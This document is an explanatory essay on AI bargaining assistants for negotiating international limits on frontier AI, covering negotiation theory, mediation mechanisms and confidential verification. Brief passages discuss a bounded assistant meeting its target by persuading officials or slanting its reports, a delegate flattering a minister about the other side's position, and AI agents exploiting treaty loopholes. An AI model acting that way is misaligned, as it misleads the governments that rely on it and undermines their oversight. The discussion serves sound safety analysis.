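# AI Bargaining Assistance in Negotiating International Limits on Advanced AI

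## What a bargaining assistant would do, and how negotiations are analysed

A bargaining assistant is an AI system limited to helping the parties to a negotiation find, compare or draft terms of agreement. Some people who work on AI safety want such systems to help rival states agree on limits to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. The proposal draws on research into keeping a capable AI system to a limited task. It also draws on the study of negotiation in management schools and political science, which has standard terms for explaining why talks succeed or fail.

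The United States and China are the clearest example of two governments that fear the same technology but also fear falling behind each other in building it. Concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' 2026 meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the meeting led to a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and a channel for AI incidents. An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what anyone may build. Actual limits would need terms, which people or an AI system would have to find.

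*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that automated negotiation could help nations and AI laboratories find, and commit to, alternatives that they all prefer to racing. The paper argues that negotiators often miss the best available outcome, especially when time is short, there are many parties, or the parties cannot share information openly. However, committing to an alternative is a very different problem from finding one, and a search tool would directly help only with finding it.

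### Three jobs

A bargaining assistant would model each party's interests, search for terms they could all accept, and draft those terms so that each party can check the others' compliance.

A party's position is the stance it takes in a negotiation, and its interests are the underlying wants and needs. To model a government's interests, an assistant would question officials, read documents and produce something like a score sheet, recording how much each possible term is worth to that government. The officials may not have the answers. *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin, eds., 2013), a report for the American Political Science Association, quotes a veteran World Trade Organization negotiator as saying that "most negotiators don't know their own bottom lines". Many ambassadors from developing countries arrive at technical talks with only vague instructions. Ministries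 within one government also want different things, so the score sheet partly reflects an internal bargain they may not have struck yet.

The search starts from these score sheets. A treaty with 20 open issues and five options on each has about 95 trillion possible versions, far more than any delegation can read. If the points simply add up from issue to issue, the number of versions hardly matters, because negotiators can use a spreadsheet to look for good trades one issue at a time. The search gets hard when issues interact (a ceiling on the size of AI training runs does little without inspection) or when the best trade involves something nobody has proposed. Having many parties makes it harder still. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), an account of a panel on a Harvard project about AI in diplomacy, gives the example of UNESCO's recommendation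 on AI ethics, whose negotiators had to process 55,000 public comments and map the positions of 193 countries. Talks between two governments, the case that matters most here, involve much less of this overload, so the argument for AI assistance is somewhat weaker there.

Drafting turns a package into text. The aim is a verifiable provision, a term written so that each party can check whether the other is observing it. A ceiling on the computing power used in any one training run at a listed site might qualify, but a promise not to build "dangerous" AI does not. Drafting such terms is part of bargaining because a term that nobody can check is worth less to both sides, which changes the scores the search began with. Inspection is separate work, and Forethought treats treaty verification as a separate family of tools.

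The work can be divided among several systems. A delegate represents the interests of a single party, while a neutral mediator hears all the parties, may hold their confidential information and proposes terms to them. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* assigns the modelling to delegates and the search to a mediator, and the human principals then accept or refuse the resulting proposal.

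### What makes the task bounded

The word "bounded" has a fairly exact meaning in AI safety. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an artificial general intelligence that follows human orders of limited scope, each of which it can complete with limited effort. It can query its users before and during the work. The opposite design, a "Sovereign", pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. One subtype of the task-directed system is the oracle, which only answers questions. A bargaining assistant is close to an oracle with a narrow subject.

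The assistant's task would be limited in four ways. It would answer a fixed question, which is what packages on these issues score above each party's minimum on that party's score sheet. It would produce a fixed output, such as five draft packages with their scores. People would decide whether to adopt any of them, and the work would have a stopping point.

The stopping point is the hardest part to specify. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* shows why with the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock. A broomstick that maximises *expected* utility will still keep adding water until it floods the workshop. It can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full enough, since its cameras or memory might be faulty, and another bucket always raises the probability a little.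 The fix is to have it accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, carry out that plan and do no more.

An assistant told to "find the agreement most likely to win both governments' consent" has no clear point at which to stop, because one more interview or simulated cabinet meeting would always raise the probability slightly. The instruction "return up to five packages above both stated minimums by Friday, then stop" avoids this problem by limiting the number of packages and setting a deadline.

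A threshold is still not enough, as Arbital concedes, because flooding the workshop also has a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. A bargaining assistant could similarly get its packages to meet the threshold by talking officials into wanting less, or by slanting its account of what the other side will accept. The fixed question therefore has to take the parties' preferences as they state them and rule out persuasion as a way to meet the threshold.

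Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* suggests keeping a powerful AI from modelling minds in any detail, since many of the ways such a system could go wrong seem to depend on a good model of the people around it. This conflicts with the purpose of a bargaining assistant, which is to model what people want. The conflict grows more serious as the modelling becomes more detailed. A table of weights that a foreign ministry fills in is a simple model. A system that infers from cables and speeches how far a president will compromise has a much more detailed one, and is probably the kind a government would pay for.

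*The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1987) describes an early example of the thin kind, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called ONDINE II that served as a neutral third party between two negotiators. The two sides first agreed on the list of issues. Each then confidentially entered how it valued them and the least it would accept. ONDINE II reported whether any deal was possible and, if not, prompted the negotiators for new information. If a deal was possible, it calculated the agreements that neither side could improve on except at the other's expense. The negotiators could look at these agreements or learn only that their own draft was not among them. People made every decision. Nyhart and Samarasan were presenting a research plan and had no results yet, and they expected that users might try to manipulate the program.

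### Reservation values and the zone of possible agreement

Negotiation scholars call the "least it would accept" a party's reservation value, the worst outcome it would take before preferring no agreement. It depends on the party's best alternative to a deal. The zone of possible agreement is the set of terms that every party prefers to no agreement. If a seller will take no less than 90 and a buyer will pay up to 100, the zone runs from 90 to 100. If the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, the zone is empty. Rowe writes in the teaching note *More Terms in Negotiation* that there will then be no settlement unless someone's reservation value changes.

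Parties misjudge these limits, and sometimes lose a deal as a result. In 1977 Mexico wanted to sell newly discovered natural gas to the United States, which was short of it, and investment bankers expected easy agreement. Mansbridge and Martin recount that the Mexican side took the world oil price as the fair reference, while the United States could buy Canadian gas for less. Mexico's negotiator evidently thought the American refusal was a bluff, but it was not, and the talks ended with no deal.

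The alternative to an agreement limiting AI is to keep racing, so a government's reservation value depends on how it expects the race to end. A government that expects to win safely will demand much more before it stops than one that thinks the race may end in disaster for everybody. Partisans are known to be biased in such beliefs. In experiments where everyone had the same information, people assigned to a side overestimated the value of their own outside options. Two governments can each think they are the likely winner, which shrinks the zone of possible agreement. Mansbridge and Martin also admit that reservation values are difficult to measure in historical international cases, which is a reason to be suspicious of any number given for a current negotiation.

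### Dividing a sum and trading across issues

Distributive bargaining divides a fixed sum, so whatever one side wins, the other loses. Integrative bargaining looks for joint gains, which are changes to the terms that make at least one party better off and none worse off. The standard example, which *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024) traces to a 1925 lecture by the management writer Mary Parker Follett, is of two sisters who cut their only orange in half. One needed only the peel and the other only the juice, so each could have had everything she wanted.

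Real negotiations mix the two kinds. Sebenius (1992), in *Negotiation Analysis*, puts the tension between creating value together and claiming it for oneself near the centre of the field. Chang and colleagues built a mathematical model of how claiming value can interfere with creating it. Two players first decide jointly how much to learn about a possible alternative to the status quo, then divide any surplus it brings. Each player has its own cost of learning, *k*, and receives a share of the surplus, *q*, set by its bargaining power. The higher a player's ratio *q*/*k*, the more it wants to keep learning. Because the learning is joint, a player with a small share and a high cost can end the search for both. A party with too much bargaining power can therefore lose, because the other party has too little reason to continue.

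An assistant would lower *k*. If it did so for both sides alike, they should search further. If one state had a far better assistant than its rival, the gap between their ratios could widen. In the model, a player can end up worse off if its counterpart becomes too able. This is a modest argument for shared tools, but the model leaves out private information, and rival states have plenty of it.

### The same negotiation at 40, 60 and 85

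A better search can matter when the parties have different priorities. Suppose two parties negotiate over two issues, and each divides 100 points between the issues according to importance. The first party puts 80 points on issue A and 20 on issue B, and the second does the reverse. If they split both issues equally, each gets 50 points. If each concedes the issue it cares less about, each gets 80.

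Whether either outcome produces a deal depends on the reservation values.

| Reservation value of each party | Split both issues (50 each) | Trade across issues (80 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | both accept | both accept |
| 60 | both refuse | both accept |
| 85 | both refuse | both refuse |

If each party insists on a score of at least 40, even a crude split succeeds, though a search across issues would improve the deal. If each insists on 60, only such a search finds an agreement. If each insists on 85, no agreement is possible. When *x* is the first party's share of issue A and *y* is its share of issue B, the two scores add up to 100 + 60(*x* − *y*). This total is never more than 160, and the parties would need 170.

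Whether a deal is possible depends on both parties' minimums, so one party's high minimum does not by itself rule out a deal. If the first party needs 85 points and the second needs only 55, they can still agree. The first takes all of A and a quarter of B, which gives it 85 points, and the second takes the rest of B, which gives it 60.

Negotiators do miss deals that would benefit both sides. Mansbridge and Martin cite a 1996 meta-analysis of two-party negotiation experiments in which negotiators failed, on average, to notice shared interests 46% of the time. Even after several rounds of talks, they settled 20% of the time for agreements that left gains unclaimed. Something similar may have happened in the Vietnam War. In the 1990s, American and Vietnamese representatives, some of whom had taken part in the wartime decisions, studied formerly secret documents together. They concluded in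 hindsight that both governments had preferred a peaceful settlement in the late 1960s and that several peace initiatives could have succeeded.

A zone of possible agreement can also appear empty because the parties are considering too few issues. In a classroom case, the owner of a service station wants at least $500,000 and the buyer will pay at most $400,000, so they can't agree on price alone. But the owner also wants a job when he comes back from a long trip, and the buyer needs a manager, so $395,000 plus the job suits them both. Only 39% of student pairs found this deal, compared with 76% when the buyers were told to think about what the seller wanted and why. This suggests that an AI assistant could help by drawing attention to the other side's interests. To be worth building, though, it would have to outperform a few sentences of advice, which nearly doubled the success rate here.

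Nyhart and Samarasan write that if the list of issues is complete and the zone is still empty, "no amount of negotiation will solve the problem." A change in the reservation values might help, for example if both governments came to think the race more dangerous than they had supposed. Forethought hopes that trusted AI forecasts could bring rivals' expectations closer together, but that is a forecaster's job, and a bargaining assistant that took it on would no longer be taking the parties' preferences as given.

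How much a bargaining assistant could help negotiate limits on frontier AI depends on which of these three situations the rival governments are in. At 40, their diplomats can manage without help. At 85, an assistant can do little more than tell them that they are in that situation. The search decides the outcome only at 60, and even then the parties have reasons to misstate their limits, which may prevent a deal that is possible in theory, and they are able to cheat on any deal they reach.

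## Proposals for AI delegates, mediators and confidential inspectors

Proposals for AI in negotiations go beyond searching for terms to include mediators that could keep each side's secrets and inspectors that could check compliance without revealing what they saw. These are designs, and some parts of the most ambitious ones are beyond present technology, according to their proponents. Proponents also disagree about why states fail to reach deals. Some blame a lack of time and attention, or "bandwidth", while others put more weight on secrecy or distrust.

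### The case for building the tools early

In their 2025 Forethought paper on AI tools, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention all three obstacles and suggest an AI remedy for each. If negotiators lack time and attention, AI could explore a large range of possible agreements and assess how different coalitions would view them. If they can't speak openly, it could confidentially process their private information (facts about a party's aims, abilities or limits that the others do not know). If they distrust each other, it could serve as an arms inspector that does not leak what it learns, and a robust enough system might enforce parts of a treaty.

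The paper's main recommendation is to speed up such applications instead of waiting for the market to supply them. Investors will soon fund most valuable tools anyway, so extra effort could not bring one forward by decades, and might bring the most profitable ones forward by only weeks or months. Tools with few paying customers might arrive years earlier with some help, and treaty negotiation has very few customers. When AI is improving fast, even a few months could determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that a team can usually build a helpful tool without others' agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require consensus.

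Developers could start by building benchmarks for negotiation tools, which they could then train against. They could also write software that gets more out of existing models, even if the next model makes it obsolete. Supporters could press AI companies to reserve computing power for these uses and help institutions prepare to adopt the tools. The paper suggests that around 30% of the people who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already be focusing on such applications.

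Adoption looks like the hardest part for treaties. Forethought's 2026 design sketches predict that diplomats will probably take up these tools more slowly than businesses, and a benchmark would do little to persuade a foreign ministry that refuses to put its instructions into a computer. The search for a deal needs less help than it did in early 2025 because general AI models have improved so much. The gaps the sketches describe for high-stakes use are mostly in security, reliability and trust.

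### Delegates

The delegate in Forethought's sketches reads the background documents, questions its principal (the party it works for) about the points it is least sure of, and builds a model of what the principal wants. It then models the negotiation, chooses a strategy, and comes back with a proposal and an analysis of the trade-offs and why it would be difficult to get more. A government that has to defend a concession at home might find the analysis as useful as the proposal.

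The delegate also returns with questions along the way, but only when the matter is important enough and it is not confident that it knows its principal's view. It would therefore not ask about an important matter on which it was confident but wrong. This is a sensible way to save people's time on office matters, but in treaty talks the delegate should probably check whenever a matter is important, however confident it is.

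Forethought thinks people can already experiment with delegates, and suggests starting with disputes such as where to set the office thermostat. It considers today's systems aligned enough for many practical purposes. However, nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably serve its principal's best interests instead of pleasing the principal in the short term. A delegate that tries to please might tell a minister that the other side is about to give way, and the minister would then hold out for terms that no one will offer.

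Legal scholars described something close to a delegate before the current language models existed. *High-Tech International Law* (Deeks, 2020) explains how a government's lawyers could use machine learning to prepare for treaty talks. Deeks's main concern is that lawyers lack the time to read thousands of treaties and that negotiators who work in a foreign language miss things. The United Nations holds millions of documents that record what states have said and how they have voted. One program could count how often a state raises each topic, and another could classify whether it does so with approval or concern. In her hypothetical example, American negotiators learn that Kuwait often raises the integrity of borders and India often raises disarmament, and they shape their proposals accordingly.

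Deeks also reports that Alschner and Skougarevskiy trained a drafting program on about 1,600 bilateral investment treaties. Users could filter the results by a particular state's past practice, so that talks might start from a text reflecting what both sides had signed before. Deeks notes that this only works for common kinds of treaty. There is no stock of treaties limiting frontier AI. Language models can now draft clauses on subjects that no treaty has covered, but they have no record of what either government has conceded on frontier AI, so their predictions on that subject deserve much less confidence than predictions about an investment treaty.

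Deeks warns that a state could also exploit a rival's delegate that infers interests from documents, by tampering with what the program reads so that the state appears to care more about an issue than it does. The other side would then make a real concession in return for one that the state loses nothing by making. Another danger is that negotiators may drop a demand because the program rates it unachievable, even when their own experience suggests otherwise.

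The biggest difference between the two designs is in whom they serve. Forethought's delegates are one half of a system that looks for joint gains. Deeks writes for government lawyers who want an advantage, and she tells them that China may get one first. She sees four possible results:

- states agree on more issues, and faster
- they agree, but on terms that favour whoever has the better tools
- they agree less often, because states without the tools reject the process
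- nothing much changes

She expects the result to depend partly on the kind of negotiation. If both sides stand to gain, they may share the tools or at least the output. In a zero-sum negotiation, she expects them to keep the tools secret, and they might make agreement harder by trying to "out-predict" each other or by forming unrealistic expectations. In negotiation theory terms, such expectations raise reservation values, so rival delegates could eliminate a zone of possible agreement that existed before they were used. Maas (2021), in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, also raises the possibility that AI tools could be an "asymmetric weapon" and help erode the international legal order.

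*Large Language Models and International Law*, which Deeks co-wrote, covers newer systems and predicts that lawyers will use them to draft treaty commitments and to persuade other states to adopt those commitments. Persuasion is a normal part of a lawyer's work, but it falls outside the limited role of a bargaining assistant.

### Mediators

Two excellent delegates can still miss a deal, because each has reasons to hide its principal's limits from the other. Forethought therefore proposes a neutral mediator, run by a trusted third party, that would talk to the delegates or directly to their principals without passing on what they tell it in private. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests transparent code and cryptographic security, so that the parties would not have to rely on an operator's good faith.

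Suppose one government would open its largest data centres to inspectors in return for relief from export controls, and the other would agree. Neither wants to raise the idea first, because an offer would look like weakness and the other side might take the concession and ask for more. Each could instead tell an AI mediator, which would propose the exchange only after hearing from both. If only one were willing, the other need not find out. If the mediator did propose the exchange, each side could still guess that it had some reason to think the other might accept.

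Forethought concedes that, because of impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, and it aims for a design in which this rarely benefits anyone. It also says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not possible today. A mediator that could hold two governments' secrets about frontier AI is therefore still a goal, regardless of what a version for offices or small businesses can already do.

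Fast facilitation, another of Forethought's sketches, is closer to practical use. A system briefly interviews between 3 and 300 people in private, maps where they agree and disagree, and revises a proposal until it has broad backing. Forethought rates this as fairly feasible with current models. A government might use it to settle differences between its ministries before talks begin. The ministries would not have to give their secrets to a foreign power's system, and the delegate would get clearer instructions.

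The Cooperative AI Foundation offers funding for some of this research. Its call for proposals, *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, covers tools that improve the outcomes of negotiation, bargaining and conflict resolution, including for high-stakes problems such as armed conflict. The AI system must directly address a "mixed-motive" problem, one in which the parties' interests partly conflict. Summarising text and general data analysis do not normally qualify, which would exclude much of what Deeks recommended. The Foundation evidently thinks that conflicting interests are the difficult part.

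Applicants should also state what they count as a beneficial outcome. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests comparing results with what people achieve, which is a good test for any mediator.

### Confidential inspectors

A deal that both sides like can still fail if neither trusts the other to keep it. Inspection would help, but inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Forethought's confidential auditor is meant to avoid this.

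Two organisations, A and B, jointly hire an AI auditor and specify the questions it will answer about A. The auditor reviews all of A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then gives both organisations a report in which it answers the questions, describes how good its access was, and states whether it met any attempts to distort its conclusions. Afterwards the auditor's servers delete A's data. Under an AI agreement, B might ask whether A had carried out a training run above the agreed ceiling in the past six months. B would get an answer and some idea of how far to rely on it, without learning how A builds its models.

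An auditor can only review what it can reach. A government might hide a data centre or build a convincing fake for the auditor to examine. Forethought suggests starting with a prototype that tries to tell real environments from fake ones, and finding out whether two parties can establish exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with them. More ambitious versions might send robot inspectors to visit offices and interview employees. Forethought ranks confidential monitoring as the least feasible of its six technologies because the most useful versions may need to be very reliable. It proposes legal, financial and supply-chain audits as possible early uses.

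A simpler inspector already works in part. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes replacing an auditor that exercises judgement with a fixed piece of code. Both sides read the code and agree on it. One side then runs it on its private data, and the other receives the result with proof that the right code ran on the right data. Human inspectors can't offer the same protection because they remember what they see. OpenMined, a nonprofit organisation, ran a demonstration with the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic in which each party kept its own data hidden. Such schemes depend on hardware that can compute on data while keeping it secret, a feature of recent Nvidia AI chips.

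Harack considers this probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break in. For state secrets, he proposes a two-stage system. While a state runs its computations, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which identify the data without revealing it. Later, the state brings the data to a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee. The commitments show whether it is the original data, and the other side's tests then run on it in private.

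Parts of those tests must also stay secret, because a state that knew them in advance could prepare its computations to pass. This seems less reassuring than the simpler scheme, in which both sides can read everything that will run. The fingerprints cover only the hardware that produces them, so finding any undeclared computers would require other methods. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

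*Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) calls the general idea behind these designs structured transparency. The parties control which information flows to whom, instead of choosing between secrecy and openness. Their tools include redaction and limits on which questions an inspector may ask and how many. States could use structured transparency to give each other limited but checkable assurances about their weapons. Computational complexity, reliability and the need to establish trust are obstacles.

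*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the safeguard into AI agents themselves, which would carry out a government's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. The obstacles it identifies mainly involve distrust. Monitoring may be too intrusive to accept, a state that pulls far ahead could break a promise to share the benefits of AI, and AI agents might exploit loopholes. With the limits built in, the parties might need fewer human inspections. The paper does not cover AI that negotiates or drafts treaties, so the proposal would complement a bargaining assistant by making more of its packages credible. But each government would still need to know that its rival was not also running agents without the limits.

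### Options that governments do not consider

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) argues that governments may also fail to agree because they assume the best option is impossible and never consider it. Drexler uses a stylised table of payoffs for two great powers, each of which can either cooperate, by seeking a stable defence, or try to dominate. The first number in each pair is the first state's payoff.

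| | Second state cooperates | Second state seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **First state cooperates** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **First state seeks dominance** | +100, −100 | ±100, ±100 (uncertain) |

Rival governments think that mutual defence would not work technically, and neither will accept losing, so the race looks like the only realistic option. Drexler argues that advanced AI could change this by designing defensive weapons on a huge scale, along with the means to verify what each side has built. It could also look for mutually beneficial options that human analysts miss, and plan a gradual way out of the race. If he is right, AI could find a deal that neither government had considered, as well as improve one already under discussion.

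One reason for caution is that Drexler's plan would not be an agreement to limit frontier AI. He wants to redirect the arms race towards defence instead of stopping it, and he relies on very advanced AI to do so. Two governments that wanted to avoid building such systems could not use his plan.

The other is in the payoffs. If the second state cooperates, the first gets 100 by seeking dominance and only 95 by cooperating. If the second seeks dominance, the first is better off in an uncertain race than with a certain loss. The first state does better by seeking dominance in both cases, so it is not enough for both governments to notice the cooperative option. Drexler partly recognises this, since he says they would choose cooperation given "mutual confidence".

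His numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much confidence they would need. The calculation assumes that the race is worth 0 on average and that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *d*, which puts both states back in the race. A state that thinks its rival will comply with probability *p* then does better by complying if *p* is greater than 100(1 − *d*)/95. Without inspection, this threshold is above 1, so no amount of trust is enough. The state has to be about 95% sure of its rival if inspectors catch one cheat in ten, and about 53% sure if they catch half. The payoffs are invented and the exact percentages mean little, but on these assumptions a newly discovered option is useless without some way to check compliance.

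The threshold is this low because Drexler assigns winning only slightly more value than cooperating. He expects advanced AI to bring material abundance to both sides, but he admits that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred national soil. A government that cared about such things would need better inspection before it would comply.

The "coercive" part of the proposal is that a state which sees the cooperative option could put pressure on a rival that does not. Drexler prefers warning the rival about where the race will lead over threatening punishment, though he does not rule threats out. A government's delegate could help apply this pressure, but a mediator could not do so and remain neutral.

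### Cartels and coups

Forethought warns that tools for helping rivals cooperate might also help companies fix prices, criminals run crime rings and small groups plot coups, and that the risk is greatest when the tools are confidential. People might also become more selfish if automated systems replaced the social ties that now encourage them to treat each other well. Forethought's 2025 paper had already raised the possibility that cliques could use such tools to hold on to power, and that systems for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats or lock humanity into choices it made too early.

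Forethought has three replies. First, the benefits are very large, because coordination tools might be nearly necessary for getting through the arrival of human-level AI safely, and the rest of society could use the tools to organise against people who misuse them. Second, someone will almost certainly build the tools anyway, so careful people should start early and influence which versions appear and who gets them. Third, some versions carry little risk, such as open facilitation or widely available software that looks for weaknesses in proposed rules. Forethought still regards the balance of harm and benefit as an open question.

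The reply about low-risk versions is weakest for arms control, which needs mediators and auditors that keep secrets. The reply that the tools are coming anyway also has a problem. If businesses adopt them faster than diplomats, as Forethought expects, a cartel could have a good mediator years before two foreign ministries do. This supports Forethought's case for giving diplomacy special attention, but it also means that general progress on these tools could do harm before it helps diplomacy.

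Good and bad uses of automated negotiation may be hard to tell apart when AI companies make agreements with each other. Forethought hopes automated negotiation will help laboratories find alternatives to racing, and its later sketches list collusion between AI companies among the dangers. In both cases competitors agree to hold something back, and the difference is whether the public gains or loses. A mediator that keeps the companies' secrets would make this harder for outsiders to judge. Agreements between governments raise the same problem, because joint gains include only the gains to the parties in the talks. The United States and China might both prefer a deal that left every other country worse off, and a mediator working only for those two would have no reason to reject it.

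## Private information: what a neutral mediator can learn and settle

A mediator like the one Forethought describes needs the parties to tell it the truth, but each has a reason not to. Suppose a seller would accept anything above 40 and a buyer would pay up to 60. If both admit this and split the difference, the price is 50. If the seller claims to need 50 and the buyer is honest, the price is 55, so the seller gains 5 by lying. But if the seller claims to need more than 60, both lose a deal they wanted. The buyer has the same reason to understate what it would pay.

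Eidenmüller's *Game Over* (2024) gives three reasons why negotiators usually don't know whether a zone of possible agreement exists. They don't know each other's alternatives, they don't know each other's preferences and may lack the creativity to combine them well, and they have an incentive to misrepresent both. A bargaining assistant could supply the creativity, but the incentive to misrepresent would remain. Economists have worked out the resulting loss in a simple case.

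### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller and one buyer who negotiate over a single object for money. They proved that no set of rules can ensure a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, if four conditions hold:

- Values are private. Each party knows what the object is worth to itself but knows only the probabilities for the other, and the two values are independent.
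- The ranges overlap. Each party's value could lie anywhere within an interval, and the two intervals overlap, so a profitable trade is possible but not certain.
- Participation is voluntary. Either party can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part.
- There is no outside subsidy. The seller receives only what the buyer pays.

An eager buyer can pretend to be reluctant, so the rules must leave it at least as well off if it admits its eagerness as if it pretends. The same is true of the seller. If the rules also require every profitable trade to go ahead, the rewards for honesty add up to more than the trades are worth.

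In the standard example, each party's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the parties knew each other's values, they would trade half the time, and their combined gain would average 1/6, counting no trade as 0. To get the same trades from honest reports, the rules would have to give each party the whole gain. Those payouts would average 2/6 in total, so an outsider would have to contribute 1/6, as much as the trades themselves produce.

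Suppose there is no subsidy, and the parties each name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. A seller whose cost is 0.4 would do best against an honest buyer by claiming 0.6, which raises its expected gain from 0.09 to 0.12. But the buyer also offers less than its true value. When each responds as well as it can to the other, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. They trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they miss a deal worth 0.2.

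Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure has a higher average gain in this example. A gap of size *d* between value and cost has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. The parties miss 7 out of every 16 deals that would have benefited both, but they lose only 16% of the gains because the missed deals are the least valuable.

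A mediator can do nearly as well by asking nobody anything and simply proposing a price of 0.5. The parties then trade a quarter of the time and gain 0.5 on average when they do, for an expected gain of 1/8, or 75% of the full gain. The best possible mediator would add only nine percentage points. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed more generally that the parties lose at most half of the possible gains to private information when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

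Who runs the mediator also matters. A broker that sets the rules to maximise its own profit would allow a trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, and the total gain would fall to 1/12.

### Why more computing power does not change the result

The limit of 9/64 covers every procedure, including those nobody has invented yet. This follows from the revelation principle. In any negotiation where each party is already using its best strategy, a mediator could instead ask both parties for their true values in confidence, work out how each would have negotiated, and apply the resulting outcome. Neither party could gain by lying to this mediator, because it could then also have gained by negotiating differently, and its strategy would not have been its best. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which the parties report honestly, and Myerson and Satterthwaite found the best of these.

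Two AI delegates exchanging a million proposals a second would be another such procedure. Computing power helps them find good terms given what the parties disclose, but it gives the parties no reason to disclose more. Programming the delegates to be honest with each other would not help either, because a government could lie to its own delegate about the worst terms it would accept.

AI could make a difference by drawing on information other than what the parties tell the mediator. If a system could work out a seller's minimum price from the seller's published accounts, it would not have to rely on the seller's word. Governments know this and would presumably guard the documents that showed their limits.

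### When everyone knows that some deal is better than none

The theorem does not apply if both parties already know that a trade would benefit them. If the seller's cost is never above 0.4 and the buyer's value is never below 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 always leaves both better off. Nothing either party says affects the price, so neither has a reason to lie.

There are other exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every profitable trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a party's gains add up in money and found that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences do not depend too heavily on their private information. The paper also cites work showing that the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but that result does not help when only two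 governments are negotiating.

Common knowledge of a gain is the exception that matters most for arms control, because war is always destructive. *Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2009) asks whether any procedure could always keep the peace between two states that both know some settlement is better than fighting, if either can still choose war after seeing the proposed settlement. The states' inability to bind themselves to a settlement is part of what the political scientist James Fearon calls a commitment problem.

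Their answer depends on what the states are hiding. Suppose each knows the odds of victory but not how much a war would cost the other. A settlement that gives each state a share equal to its chance of winning is then better than war for both, whatever their costs, and neither state has to reveal anything.

Hidden strength is much harder to deal with. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equally strong states each win half the time. A strong state that does not know its opponent's strength therefore expects to win 65% of the time. If war costs each side 0.1 of the value in dispute, a strong state will demand at least 0.55 of that value. A procedure that never led to war would have to give a weak state just as much, or it would claim to be strong. Both states would then need at least 0.55, which adds up to more than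 the whole. If war cost each side 0.2, each would need only 0.45, and an even split would work.

An AI race is probably closer to the case of hidden strength, because each government keeps some of its progress secret. Fear of a catastrophe would have the same effect as expecting more damage from war. If both governments were frightened enough, and each knew that the other was, fixed terms would be enough to reach a deal and a clever mediator would add little. If they expected the race to do fairly little harm, no mediator could guarantee a deal without an outside subsidy or the power to punish.

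### What a mediator can find out, and who will believe it

A mediator must obtain information and then persuade the parties to believe what it passes on. Kydd (2003) argued in *Which Side Are You On?* that a mediator cannot overcome bluffing, because a party that would bluff to its rival will also bluff to a mediator the rival trusts.

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) gives an example of this. Two states dispute something worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.4, at a cost of 0.1. War would cost the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second knows which. The first state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It can ask for 0.5, which the second will accept in either case, or 0.9, which the second will accept only if its cost is high. Asking for 0.9 yields 0.6 on average, more than the certain 0.5, so the first state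 takes a 50% risk of war.

If a mediator asks the second state about its costs and passes on the answer, a state with high costs gets 0.1 by telling the truth and 0.5 by claiming that its costs are low. It will therefore lie, and the first state will learn nothing. Fey and Ramsay proved that this holds for any mediator who relies on what the parties say about their costs and cannot change the terms of the dispute. Such a mediator cannot help the parties reach any outcome that they could not reach by talking to each other. A fixed split of 0.4 and 0.6 would prevent war in this example, but the first state would refuse to be bound by it because it expects 0.6 from its gamble.

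Mediators with information of their own can do better. In 1990 the American envoy Robert Gates shared intelligence and the results of war games with India and Pakistan to convince both that neither would benefit from a war. Fey and Ramsay cite estimates by the political scientist Burcu Savun that mediation has a 1.4% chance of success when the mediator has no independent information and a 39.7% chance when it has a lot. Savun measured information by the mediator's diplomatic, trade and alliance ties to the disputants. Those ties also give a mediator influence, which probably explains part of the difference. In their own analysis of 688 disputes, Fey and Ramsay found that mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

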